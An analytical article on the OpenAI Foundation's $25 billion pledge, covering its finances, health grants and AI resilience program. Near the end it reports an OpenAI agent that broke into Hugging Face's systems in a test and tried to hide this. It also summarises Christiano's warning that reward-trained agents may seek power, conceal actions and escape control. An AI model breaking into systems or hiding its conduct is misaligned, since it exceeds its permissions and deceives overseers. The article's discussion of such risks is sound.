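# OpenAI's case for the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience

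## What did the OpenAI Foundation pledge in October 2025?

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. On October 28, 2025, it pledged an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", OpenAI's name for society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from the harms and disruption that AI causes. The nonprofit had begun the year with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times story on its tax filing, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts. It could pledge far more by October because a reorganization that OpenAI completed on the day of the pledge gave it a large block of shares in the company.

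OpenAI's leaders made their case for the pledge in four places that week. Bret Taylor, the board chair, wrote the formal announcement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the plan on a livestream and posted a written summary on X the same day. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, then took questions at the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts. The Forum posted the recording on October 31.

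### How a nonprofit came to control a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it scale up research and deployment, and governed that subsidiary from the start. Investors in the subsidiary could earn profits only up to a cap, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

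In 2024 OpenAI proposed removing the nonprofit from its supervising role. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. Under Delaware law, her office represents the people a nonprofit exists to serve, in this case everyone (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for a different plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Both attorneys general let the revised deal go ahead in late October 2025, on conditions that mostly concern safety and the nonprofit's control.

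That deal, the recapitalization, converted the earlier claims on OpenAI's profits into ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, has compared the nonprofit's position before and after. The nonprofit previously had about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 reporting, and the right to all profits above the cap. The group estimated from a rumored $30 billion figure that an earlier version of the plan would have given the nonprofit between 9% and 19%. In the final deal, the nonprofit gave up the above-cap profits and received 26% and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later if stated conditions are met.

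The nonprofit traded a claim that would have paid out only if OpenAI became enormously profitable for a bigger ordinary holding that already had a price. Achiam thought this was the best thing about the new structure. In the talk that OpenAI (2025) hosted, he said that the nonprofit would have waited a long time under the old structure before it had much money to use.

The company had its own reasons for becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Kwon, who used to work on the investors' side, explained that the change appeals to technology investors, who will accept the risk that the technology fails, and perhaps that the market never appears, but dislike legal risk and what he called "funky structure risk". On OpenAI's (2025) livestream, Altman put the company's commitments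 to data centers and related infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over many years, and presented the new structure as the way to make that possible. The accompanying agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside partner, included a contract to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing (Fortune, 2025), ten times the size of the charitable pledge.

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N stock, regardless of how much of the company it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this stock carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The two boards were nearly the same at the outset, with seven of the Foundation's eight directors sitting on both.

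### The stake and the warrant

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The $25 billion commitment equaled about 19% of the stake's value and 5% of the company's. If the Foundation had paid for all of it by selling shares at the October 2025 price, its stake would have dropped from 26% to about 21%. At twice that price, it would need to sell half as many shares.

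But OpenAI is a private company, so no stock exchange quotes a price for the Foundation's shares. The $500 billion figure assumes that every share is worth what some of them would sell for, and a seller with tens of billions of dollars' worth might have to accept less. To get cash for grants from its stake, the Foundation has to find private buyers, borrow against the shares, collect dividends if the company ever pays them, or wait for a public listing. OpenAI had not listed by June 2026, when it announced that it had confidentially filed paperwork for a share sale but had not decided on timing, adding that "it may be a while" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

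Achiam's remark that the nonprofit now "gets to have that capital up front" is therefore only partly right. The recapitalization did make spending possible much earlier than the old profit claim would have, but the capital was in stock, and the announcement left open how and when the shares would be turned into grants.

The warrant's condition is less clear. OpenAI describes it as a tenfold rise in its share price, measured when the warrant expires after 15 years, around October 2040. Summaries of the deal tend to describe it as a tenfold rise in the company's value within 15 years. Issuing new shares to investors can raise the company's total value without raising the share price. The timing matters too. On OpenAI's description, if the share price passed the required level in 2033 but fell back below it by 2040, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant. With no new shares, a tenfold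 rise would mean a company worth $5 trillion.

Neither the California Attorney General's memorandum nor the Delaware Department of Justice's account of its review sets out these terms, so OpenAI's page is the best authority for them. It also has a line explaining that the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price ends above the set price. A plain right to buy a fixed number of shares would not behave like that. A warrant that pays out its gain in shares would, and a small example shows how. Suppose the Foundation had a warrant over 100 shares at a set price of $10:

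- If the shares end at $9, the warrant is worthless.
- If they end at $12.50, the gain is $2.50 on each of 100 shares, or $250, which buys 20 shares.
- If they end at $20, the gain is $1,000, which buys 50 shares.

OpenAI's page gives no formula, so this is only one common arrangement that fits the description.

The main unknown is how many shares the warrant covers. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted in the week of the deal that the number was missing. It was still undisclosed in the second quarter of 2026, when PitchBook (2026) complained that investors could not work out how far the warrant would dilute their holdings. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot, has since reported that the Foundation's tax filing listed rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares at the end of 2025, separately from its equity. Those rights are presumably the warrant,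 but the estimate depends heavily on guesses about a share price in 2040 and does not give the share count.

### What the announcement promised

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the Foundation would "initially focus on a $25B commitment across two areas". In one of these, "Health and curing diseases", the Foundation would fund work that speeds up medical breakthroughs so that everyone can benefit from faster diagnosis, better treatments and cures. It would start by creating open health datasets and funding scientists.

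The other heading was "Technical solutions to AI resilience". Taylor compared what was needed to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet and now protects hospitals, banks and power grids. He promised support for practical technical solutions but named no first activity, although he had given a short list of things to fund for the health half of the pledge.

Altman described the same $25 billion somewhat differently on OpenAI's livestream. He spoke of using AI to help cure disease, and added "a lot of compute" to the data and the grants. His wording might exclude a good laboratory project that made no use of AI, which Taylor's would cover. Under the California memorandum, the company must supply the Foundation with reasonable services and resources free of charge. It is unclear whether such help, including any computing power, would count toward the $25 billion, and neither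 man addressed this.

Altman described resilience more broadly. In his X post, he included anything that might help society through the arrival of AGI, and listed economic impact alongside technical safety and cybersecurity. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder whom Altman brought on stage to explain the idea, mentioned job displacement and mental health. A program to retrain workers would fit their descriptions but would be hard to classify under "technical solutions". At the Forum, the host, Natalie Cone, introduced the commitment as money for scientific discovery, healthcare breakthroughs and "positive economic impact". She didn't mention resilience, though Kwon later named both health and resilience.

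Most of this is probably people speaking loosely in the week of a launch. Taylor's text is the one to hold the Foundation to, because it is a written statement by the chair of the board, which decides how to distribute the money.

### What it left out

Taylor did not say by when the Foundation would spend the $25 billion or how it would divide the money between health and AI resilience, and neither did Altman when he presented the plan. Both omissions make it harder to judge how generous the pledge is. Spread over five years, $25 billion is $5 billion a year, but over 25 years it is only $1 billion a year. The Foundation could also keep its pledge by spending $24 billion on health and $1 billion on resilience, or the reverse.

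The law does not clearly fill the first gap. American private foundations, the usual form for a charity funded by one large fortune, must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. Applied to the whole $130 billion, that rule would require $6.5 billion a year, enough to use up the pledge in just under four years. But the legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which is exempt from the payout rule.

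Kwon and Achiam acknowledged that little was settled. "We don't know exactly how it's going to operate yet," Achiam told OpenAI's Forum audience. He expected that learning how to use that much money would take much consultation with communities and experts. Kwon reminded the audience that it was about day three. By December 2026, the New York Times reported, the Foundation had hired more staff and detailed more of its funding priorities, though a list of priorities doesn't set an end date or a ratio.

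### The earlier fund and the Nonprofit Commission

Taylor wrote that the pledge builds on two earlier efforts. One was the $50 million People-First AI Fund for nonprofits, which Achiam described as partnerships with small community organizations to improve AI literacy and solve local problems. The fund is 0.2% of the size of the $25 billion pledge. All of the nonprofit's grants in 2025 totaled about $41 million, according to its tax filing, so at least $9 million of the fund was still to be awarded at the end of that year.

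A second round of $50 million followed on October 1, 2026, for 163 organizations in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the money is unrestricted and that grantees may use any company's AI tools or none. The recipients include a legal aid office in Bakersfield, a jazz workshop in Nashville and a newsroom in Honolulu. Hardly any of this money funds disease research or resilience in Taylor's technical sense, so it makes more sense to count it separately from the $25 billion.

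The other effort was the Nonprofit Commission, a group that OpenAI had consulted about what its nonprofit might become. Taylor invoked the Commission's recommendations but did not list them or identify any that pointed to health or resilience. A Forum member, Christy Connor, asked how the Foundation would staff itself to carry out the items in the Commission's report. Kwon replied that the board would decide, and would look for people experienced in running large nonprofits. Achiam added that the company could lend staff and technology in the meantime. Neither connected an item in the report to the two causes in his answer. The Commission may well have shaped the pledge, but OpenAI's leaders argued for health and resilience on other grounds.

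## Why did OpenAI choose health and curing disease?

Altman began his case for the health part of the pledge with science in general. On OpenAI's livestream of October 28, 2025, he said science is one of the main ways the world improves, "along with the institutions that broadly distribute the benefits of that". In an X post that day, he went further and called science and those institutions the most important ways that quality of life improves over time.

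He also thought it plausible that AI models would begin to make small discoveries in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028. Money for data, computing power and scientists could then turn that ability into cures. He expected the Foundation to fund other things eventually, but he wanted it to "knock something out of the park" first, and curing disease was at the top of his list.

OpenAI was aiming to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Achiam told OpenAI's Forum audience that he expected it to help find new cures, and that this expectation was part of how the company was thinking about the $25 billion. Kwon hoped that within five years the health money would contribute to a breakthrough that made a real difference to many people's lives.

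### From a discovery to a medicine

The premise about science is plausible, but it isn't specific to disease. Cheap energy and better materials would also improve lives, and Altman mentioned both on the same livestream. Neither he nor Achiam explained why medicine should come first. Achiam said he wanted the Foundation's choices to "feel good in the heart to everybody", and curing disease probably has fewer opponents than almost anything else a technology company's charity could take on. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the field, since Altman has said it might take a royalty on drugs that other firms discover with its models (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026).

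The timetable is a bigger problem. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), a new drug in the United States takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to regulatory approval. Only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. At that pace, a target that AI discovered in 2028 would lead to a medicine between 2038 and 2043, if at all. AI may well shorten the laboratory stages, but researchers still need time to observe how patients in trials respond. If Kwon's breakthrough comes by 2030, it is more likely to be a diagnostic test, a new use for an old drug or a scientific finding than a new medicine in pharmacies.

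### The shortage of data

The Foundation gave a fuller reason almost a year later, when it launched a program to pay for shared scientific data. In *Public Data for Health* (2026), Abhishaike Mahajan and Jacob Trefethen, who runs the Foundation's work on disease, began by contrasting biology with mathematics. In parts of mathematics, people can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data, and AI systems had already started contributing new knowledge there. In biology, somebody usually has to measure something. They therefore expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to need more observations as well as more intelligent models.

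OpenAI also argued that some datasets would have enormous public value but may never exist, because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. A charity can pay because it doesn't have to earn the money back.

This is a better argument for charitable spending than Altman's. In his version, progress comes mostly from AI becoming more capable, and AI companies are already paying for that. If progress is instead limited by a lack of measurements that nobody else will fund, a grant can change the outcome.

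OpenADMET, one of the first grantees, is a good test of this. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which describe how the body handles a drug and whether the drug harms it. Chemists usually start with a protein involved in a disease and look for a small molecule that acts on it. They must then adjust the molecule so that it reaches the right part of the body, stays there long enough and doesn't poison the patient. According to *AVOID-OME*, in which the US government health research agency ARPA-H describes a project it funded, developers often leave this step until late, and costly failures follow.

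OpenADMET measures how molecules interact with "anti-targets", the proteins that a drug should leave alone. One of them, PXR, senses foreign chemicals and prompts the body to clear drugs faster. With enough measurements, an AI model could predict these interactions before chemists spend years on a molecule. The project also runs blind challenges, in which entrants predict results that the organizers have measured but not released. OpenADMET took the idea from CASP, the contest in which the AI system AlphaFold2 transformed the prediction of protein structures. AlphaFold2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures, and Mahajan and Trefethen hope for something similar from OpenADMET.

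A drug company has a reason to want these measurements but little reason to publish them. PXR causes problems for drugs against many diseases. A company that mapped it thoroughly would bear the whole cost, and its competitors would get any results it shared for free. If it kept the results secret, every other company would have to repeat the work.

Companies do compete hard to make better predictions. Inductive Bio (2026), a private firm, announced that its models had come first among more than 370 submissions in an OpenADMET challenge, ahead of entries from large pharmaceutical companies. So industry does not neglect the subject, and the incentive problem concerns sharing data.

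OpenADMET also started without OpenAI's support. ARPA-H provided its initial funding, and the Gates Foundation contributed later. By July 2026, two months before the OpenAI Foundation announced its support, the project had made nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds, which Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026) describes as more than a tenfold increase in the public data. That record makes the grant fairly low-risk. But some funders were already willing to pay for shared data, so the grant is weaker evidence that the data would otherwise never exist.

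Mahajan and Trefethen note that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because it is hard to predict how they will behave in the body. Even complete success in improving ADMET data would prevent only some of these failures. Many drugs reach their target and still don't help, because the target was the wrong one.

CTD Commons, another grantee, arguably fits the incentive argument better. A Common Technical Document, or CTD, records the full history of an experimental drug, including animal toxicology, manufacturing details and correspondence with the US regulator. CTD Commons will try to acquire these documents from failed or shelved drug programs and publish them. A company that has given up on a drug has little to gain from publishing them itself, so later teams may repeat its mistakes.

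### Where the health money has gone

In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programs. He named three areas for the health work: Alzheimer's disease, public data, and high-mortality diseases that receive too little funding. Work on these underfunded diseases would begin with a workshop. He also announced that the health program would be led by Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization.

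| Announced | Program | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | AI for Alzheimer's | Over $100 million | Six research institutions |
| August 2026 | AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy | $100 million | Common Health Coalition, starting with hepatitis C |
| September 2026 | Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Nonprofits and universities, including OpenADMET, CTD Commons and the University of North Carolina (UNC) |

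The Alzheimer's recipients include the University of California, San Francisco, and the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto (Local News Matters, 2026). Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer’s*, argued that the disease suits AI because it has many interacting causes, from genetic risks to inflammation, and AI can reason across many types of data at once. Researchers at Arc, for example, will expose lab-grown models of brain tissue to different combinations of risk factors, train an AI model on the results, and use it to guide the next experiments. Other grants support drug design, open datasets and biological markers that would help doctors diagnose the disease.

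Some of the money will test treatments whose patents have run out or never existed. Trefethen mentioned the off-patent shingles vaccine and lithium orotate, a lithium salt that reversed signs of the disease in mice. Evidence for both is suggestive, but a company that paid for a large trial could not expect to recover the cost. This is the same incentive argument made for the data program five months later, applied here to the trial itself.

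Trefethen called Alzheimer's "a clear test of AI's ability to change what is possible in human health". Researchers have tried more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all either failed to work or had unwanted side effects. That makes the disease an odd choice for the early success that Altman wanted. Trefethen warned of setbacks and did not expect a sudden result.

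The largest single award in the data program appears to be $40 million for UNC's Lineberger cancer center. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) says only that the announcement came as the Foundation launched Public Data for Health. But Mahajan and Trefethen list the same UNC project among the examples of what their $125 million supports, so the $40 million is part of that sum and makes up nearly a third of it.

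UNC will use its grant to work on personalized cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to attack proteins on the surface of a tumor. Vaccine designers currently infer those proteins from the tumor's genetic sequence. UNC will measure them directly across hundreds of tumors, check how strongly the immune system reacts, and publish the data without patients' identities. It will also compare several vaccine formulations in clinical trials for one type of breast cancer.

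The hepatitis C grant, by contrast, is meant to get an existing cure to more patients. Makanju pointed out in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that a highly effective cure has existed for more than a decade, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. The Common Health Coalition will use AI tools to find patients who have dropped out of care and help staff follow up with them. It aims to at least double cure rates in eight states and localities over two years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*. Of the health grants, this one most directly addresses the half of Altman's premise about institutions that spread the benefits of science. It also has the nearest deadline and a result that outsiders can check.

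Anna Makanju, who runs a separate program from Trefethen's, did not assign the hepatitis C money to the $25 billion in her announcement. The two science programs total about $225 million, or 0.9% of the pledge, without that money and about 1.3% with it. Health groups have also received smaller sums through the community grants. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, health was a strong theme in the $9.5 million that completed the first fund.

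### Does curing disease fit the nonprofit's purpose?

A charity has to use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. Rob Wiblin read out the OpenAI nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode from the week after the recapitalization. The certificate's purpose clause opens with the AGI mission and also allows the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits".

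A cure that scientists find with the help of AI fits those words fairly well, though "such technology" could mean only AGI, which would exclude the AI tools now in laboratories. In its December 2024 plan for the nonprofit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had learned to treat the mission as a continuous objective rather than the building of any single system. On that reading, the benefits of today's models count as well.

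Health projects that barely use AI are harder to connect to AGI. Wiblin called medical research a worthy cause but "a little bit of an odd fit" unless the researchers were using AI or something like it. The Arc Institute's project clearly meets that condition. A trial of lithium orotate might be excellent medicine, but it has little connection to AGI, even if AI helps analyze the patients' data.

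The same December 2024 plan, which proposed that the nonprofit would "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", drew sharper criticism. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told Wiblin he was struck that the list mentioned neither AI safety nor the mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The purpose clause partly supports his criticism. It leaves room for health care as one of AI's benefits, but the 2024 list had no stated connection to AI, and the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

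The October 2025 pledge fixed much of this. It dropped education from the list and added AI resilience. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer co-wrote, called the philanthropic plans laudable if OpenAI carried them out well.

The older list also complicates Altman's account of why OpenAI chose health. OpenAI included health care on that list ten months before he presented his argument from science, and gave no reason for it. He and his colleagues may already have had that argument in mind, or they may have chosen health because it was a natural thing for a large charity to fund and linked it to AI discoveries later.

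### Did OpenAI compare health with other causes?

The people in this debate who wanted more money for AI safety did not ask the Foundation to abandon health. Whitmer hoped the first two causes were a minimum and promised to press for more work on safety. Wiblin thought it was a shame that the Foundation had not addressed more of the problem of bringing AGI, and eventually superintelligence, into society.

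David Manheim (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *$1 billion is not enough*. He argued that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is the company's job, and that the Foundation should demand this work from the company and should not need to pay for it separately. He suggested that the charitable money go to GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their impact, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. According to a comment on *$1 billion is not enough*, it is much easier to give well in public health than in AI safety because public health has mature ways of evaluating impact.

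That argument supports proven health programs, but the Foundation has mostly funded research. Manheim put the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities at around $5,000. At that price, the $100 million for Alzheimer's would save about 20,000 lives if it went to those charities instead. The research could do far more good if it led to a treatment for a disease that affects millions, or it could produce nothing that helps patients. Gizmodo made a more modest case for the Alzheimer's grants, arguing that AI will not cure every disease, but that money speeds up medical research and these grants pay human scientists to do it.

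OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison. Its Nonprofit Commission is the most likely place to find one, since OpenAI asked it to help identify the most urgent problems nonprofits face and to hear from leaders in health, science, education and public services. But according to WTOP's summary, the commission recommended giving the nonprofit much more money and consulting communities about how AI affects them. Those recommendations would not help a board decide whether to fund Alzheimer's research rather than malaria nets or schools.

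At the Forum that week, Achiam was still asking how the Foundation should choose among "all kinds of problems". He talked about clean water, electricity, food and roads as needs it might one day help meet, but didn't weigh them against disease. In an update in March 2026, Taylor explained why health was promising but didn't show that it was more promising than the alternatives.

The Foundation has made comparisons within health. Trefethen compared Alzheimer's with heart disease, infectious disease and cancer, and noted that death rates had fallen for the other three. Mahajan and Trefethen also published criteria for choosing datasets, favoring data that are scarce, that measure biology directly, or that follow it across several steps. But Trefethen was appointed five months after the pledge, when the board had already chosen health.

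## Why did OpenAI choose AI resilience rather than AI safety alone?

OpenAI's 2024 list of causes included health care but not AI resilience. The term was new in the October 2025 pledge, and OpenAI's leaders had to explain why the Foundation should fund something broader than AI safety. In June 2026, Zaremba, who by then ran the Foundation's resilience program, gave the plainest answer in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considered alignment critical, but "only one part of the puzzle".

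Job losses are an example of what he meant. An employer can replace half the staff with a model that follows its instructions perfectly, and better alignment would do nothing for the people who lost their jobs.

### A changing definition

The phrase "technical solutions", which Taylor used in October 2025, would cover a faster test for new viruses or software that finds security flaws, but probably not research on how chatbots affect children. Altman's description in an X post the same day was broad enough to cover almost everything.

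The OpenAI Foundation describes the program on its website as "practical technical solutions for maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". Like Taylor's description, this one covers only technical solutions, but the purpose it gives is nearly as broad as Altman's. An AI tool for designing drugs would fit this description, even though health has its own program.

In March 2026, Taylor named three areas to start with, leaving out cybersecurity, the industry he had used as his model for resilience five months earlier. In June, Zaremba included it among four areas, chosen because they had large near-term risks and the Foundation could have an immediate effect on them. He said the Foundation would expand to others over time. None of the four covers political disinformation or the use of AI to concentrate power. By August, when the Foundation advertised for a grantmaker in OpenAI Foundation's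 *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the resilience team's list again included the economy.

| Version | Areas named | Jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, October 2025 | None, only "technical solutions" | Not mentioned |
| Altman, October 2025 | Technical safety, cybersecurity and "much more" | Included |
| Taylor, March 2026 | Children and youth, biosecurity, AI model safety | Separate program |
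| Zaremba, June 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity, AI model safety, young people | Part of the agenda, but a separate program |
| Job advertisement, August 2026 | The same four as Zaremba | Included |

### The pandemic example

On OpenAI's livestream in October 2025, Zaremba explained the difference between safety and resilience with the example of someone using AI to start a pandemic. OpenAI can make its models refuse dangerous questions about viruses. But if ChatGPT refuses, that person can try other developers' models, and Zaremba thought it very likely that one of them would help. Society would then need to respond quickly to the outbreak.

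One of the Foundation's grants shows what this could involve. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, announced in *Building a three day early warning* that the Foundation had given it $17.2 million to detect outbreaks faster. Traditional monitoring looks for pathogens on a list, so it could miss one that an attacker engineered to match nothing on it. SecureBio instead reads all the genetic material in a wastewater sample or nasal swab, and uses software to look for signs of genetic engineering.

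SecureBio currently takes 14 days to get from collecting a sample to a result that someone can act on, and it aims to cut that to three days within a year. If infections double every three days, they would grow about 13-fold over the 11 days saved, so an outbreak that would have reached 130,000 people by the time of the alert would instead have reached about 10,000. This assumes that the sample contains the pathogen, so SecureBio will also add nasal swabs in three more cities and process more samples each week.

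An alert alone doesn't stop an outbreak. Zaremba also wants to make it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials, and to improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments. He favors measures that work against many pathogens, because nobody can predict which one an attacker would choose.

Altman made the argument more broadly in March 2026, when he wrote on X that AI will bring new threats and that no company can "sufficiently mitigate these on its own" (Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* (2026)). He called for a society-wide response. Kwon had made a related point at the OpenAI Forum in October 2025, when he said he hoped the nonprofit would "fill institutional gaps". He thought society probably needs new kinds of civic organizations to deal with AI, and that they should focus on technical solutions.

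The argument works well for biology, where a single careless developer could cause a disaster. It doesn't establish how to divide spending between detection and making models safer. Laws that bind every developer would also help with the models that OpenAI doesn't control, but Zaremba's essay focuses on research, public infrastructure and industry coordination.

Better defenses could also tempt developers to relax their safeguards. SecureBio's project would do little to justify that, because it would detect an attack only after people were infected. SecureBio notes that a system that could protect a whole country would need much more money.

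### What do fire, electricity and the internet prove?

On the livestream, Zaremba made the same comparison with internet security as Taylor. In the internet's early days, people were afraid to enter their credit card numbers, and when a virus spread they called each other to warn that computers should be disconnected, but now they keep their life savings online.

In his June 2026 essay he added the examples of fire and electricity. Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities, until they developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code made it safe enough for a child to use.

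Zaremba wrote that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe." He used these cases to argue that a dangerous technology can become an ordinary one, and that this takes many institutions besides the inventor.

The history supports both points, but it also shows that people learned from accidents that society as a whole could recover from, even when they were terrible for those involved. After cities burned and electricians died, survivors could study what had gone wrong before they wrote the next code. A bank could refund a customer whose card number was stolen.

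Engineered pandemics fit this pattern only partly. Scientists can practice detection on ordinary outbreaks and test cleaner indoor air against flu. But a pathogen copies itself, so a single release could kill millions before anyone learned from it. An attacker could also study the defenses and design around them, which is why SecureBio plans to hire outside consultants to attack its detection system.

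Loss of control over AI fits even less well. There have been small accidents to learn from. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that during a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. Engineers can study an incident like that, but they would have no such chance after an AI system had taken control for good. Lessons from weaker models may also not apply to a system that is much better at hiding its behavior.

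Zaremba wrote that the critical difference between AI and fire or electricity is speed. Societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but he argued that they will have only years with AI, so they must build the protections alongside the technology. The short timeline is a good reason to spend early, but it also makes the history less reassuring, because the Foundation would have to anticipate many accidents, where earlier societies could learn from them afterward.

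The Foundation hopes that AI can speed up the defenders as well. Its AI Resources team will supply grantees with AI models and computing power, and study when these are worth more to them than cash. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, the team's core hypothesis is that "increasingly capable AI can be directed at the challenges it creates". Cybersecurity is the clearest case, since a model that finds flaws can help a hospital repair them or a criminal exploit them. Large companies can pay for this themselves, so Zaremba wants to focus on important organizations that can't.

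### Does the term weaken the case for safety?

In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, Alex Heath (2026) took Zaremba's use of the word "resilience" to imply that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and as something for society to withstand. Zaremba's comments support this reading. He told Heath, "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity," and concluded that people must be resilient to the outcomes.

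That remark makes a weaker case than the essay does. Fire is a poor comparison because nobody designed it, while companies decide what to train their AI models to do and when to release them. Electricity is also a poor example, because insulated wires and circuit breakers made the electrical system itself safer. Independent laboratories test products before people use them, which is closer to AI model safety than to cleaning up afterwards.

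Heath's conclusion still goes further than Zaremba's argument requires. People can prepare for a pandemic without believing that one is inevitable, and the pandemic example assumes only that some other developer will be careless. But Zaremba's essay does not discuss slowing AI down, which companies can do. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was slowing its own model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, The Straits Times reported.

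Another worry is that the Foundation could call a broad program safety work while spending little on making AI controllable. Altman encouraged this broader use of the term when he wrote that Zaremba had ideas for "a new kind of AI safety". Research on children and chatbots may be valuable, but it wouldn't reduce the chance of a powerful model deceiving its developers. Whitmer, who wanted more money for safety than the original pledge seemed to offer, had reason to press for details.

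Manheim, by contrast, thinks alignment is the company's job, not the charity's. Zaremba agreed that AI companies already invest heavily in model safety, but argued that the field also needs independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. A company can't supply independent checks on itself, but having its largest charitable shareholder pay for them also creates a conflict of interest.

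Zaremba responds to the worry about dilution by saying that alignment remains "central to our work". The best test of that would be how much the Foundation spends on AI model safety.

### Paul Christiano's appointment and warning

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed as a director Paul Christiano, who considers loss of control an urgent danger. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from matters that concern OpenAI.

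Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation specified that he is a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and, under the California memorandum, can halt a model's release.

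Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, explained why he thinks the danger is close. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. If this feedback is strong enough, the first six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

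Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power or hide what it has done because doing so earns more reward. Christiano expects that if people build superintelligent AI without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that most people could die. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, which he called rough statements of his beliefs.

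He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He called for domestic and international coordination, and said that developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down when necessary. This goes well beyond Zaremba's essay.

Readers of his statement disagreed about the appointment. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that the connection had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity. That reader resigned from Constellation, a community of AI safety researchers where Christiano's ideas are influential. Another thought the role was defensible and trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if that changed. Others asked what the committee does and whether it could hire researchers who don't work for the company.

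Faster virus detection and better cyberdefenses might limit some of the damage an uncontrolled AI could do, but they would not give people back control. If Christiano's warning about the next three years is right, AI model safety needs money sooner than the other areas do.

### Where the resilience money has gone

In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and would soon make them public. SecureBio's $17.2 million is about 13% of that sum, although SecureBio does not say whether its grant is part of it. The money should make a real difference to the project, because the cost of supplies had kept SecureBio's laboratory well below its capacity of more than 80 samples a week.

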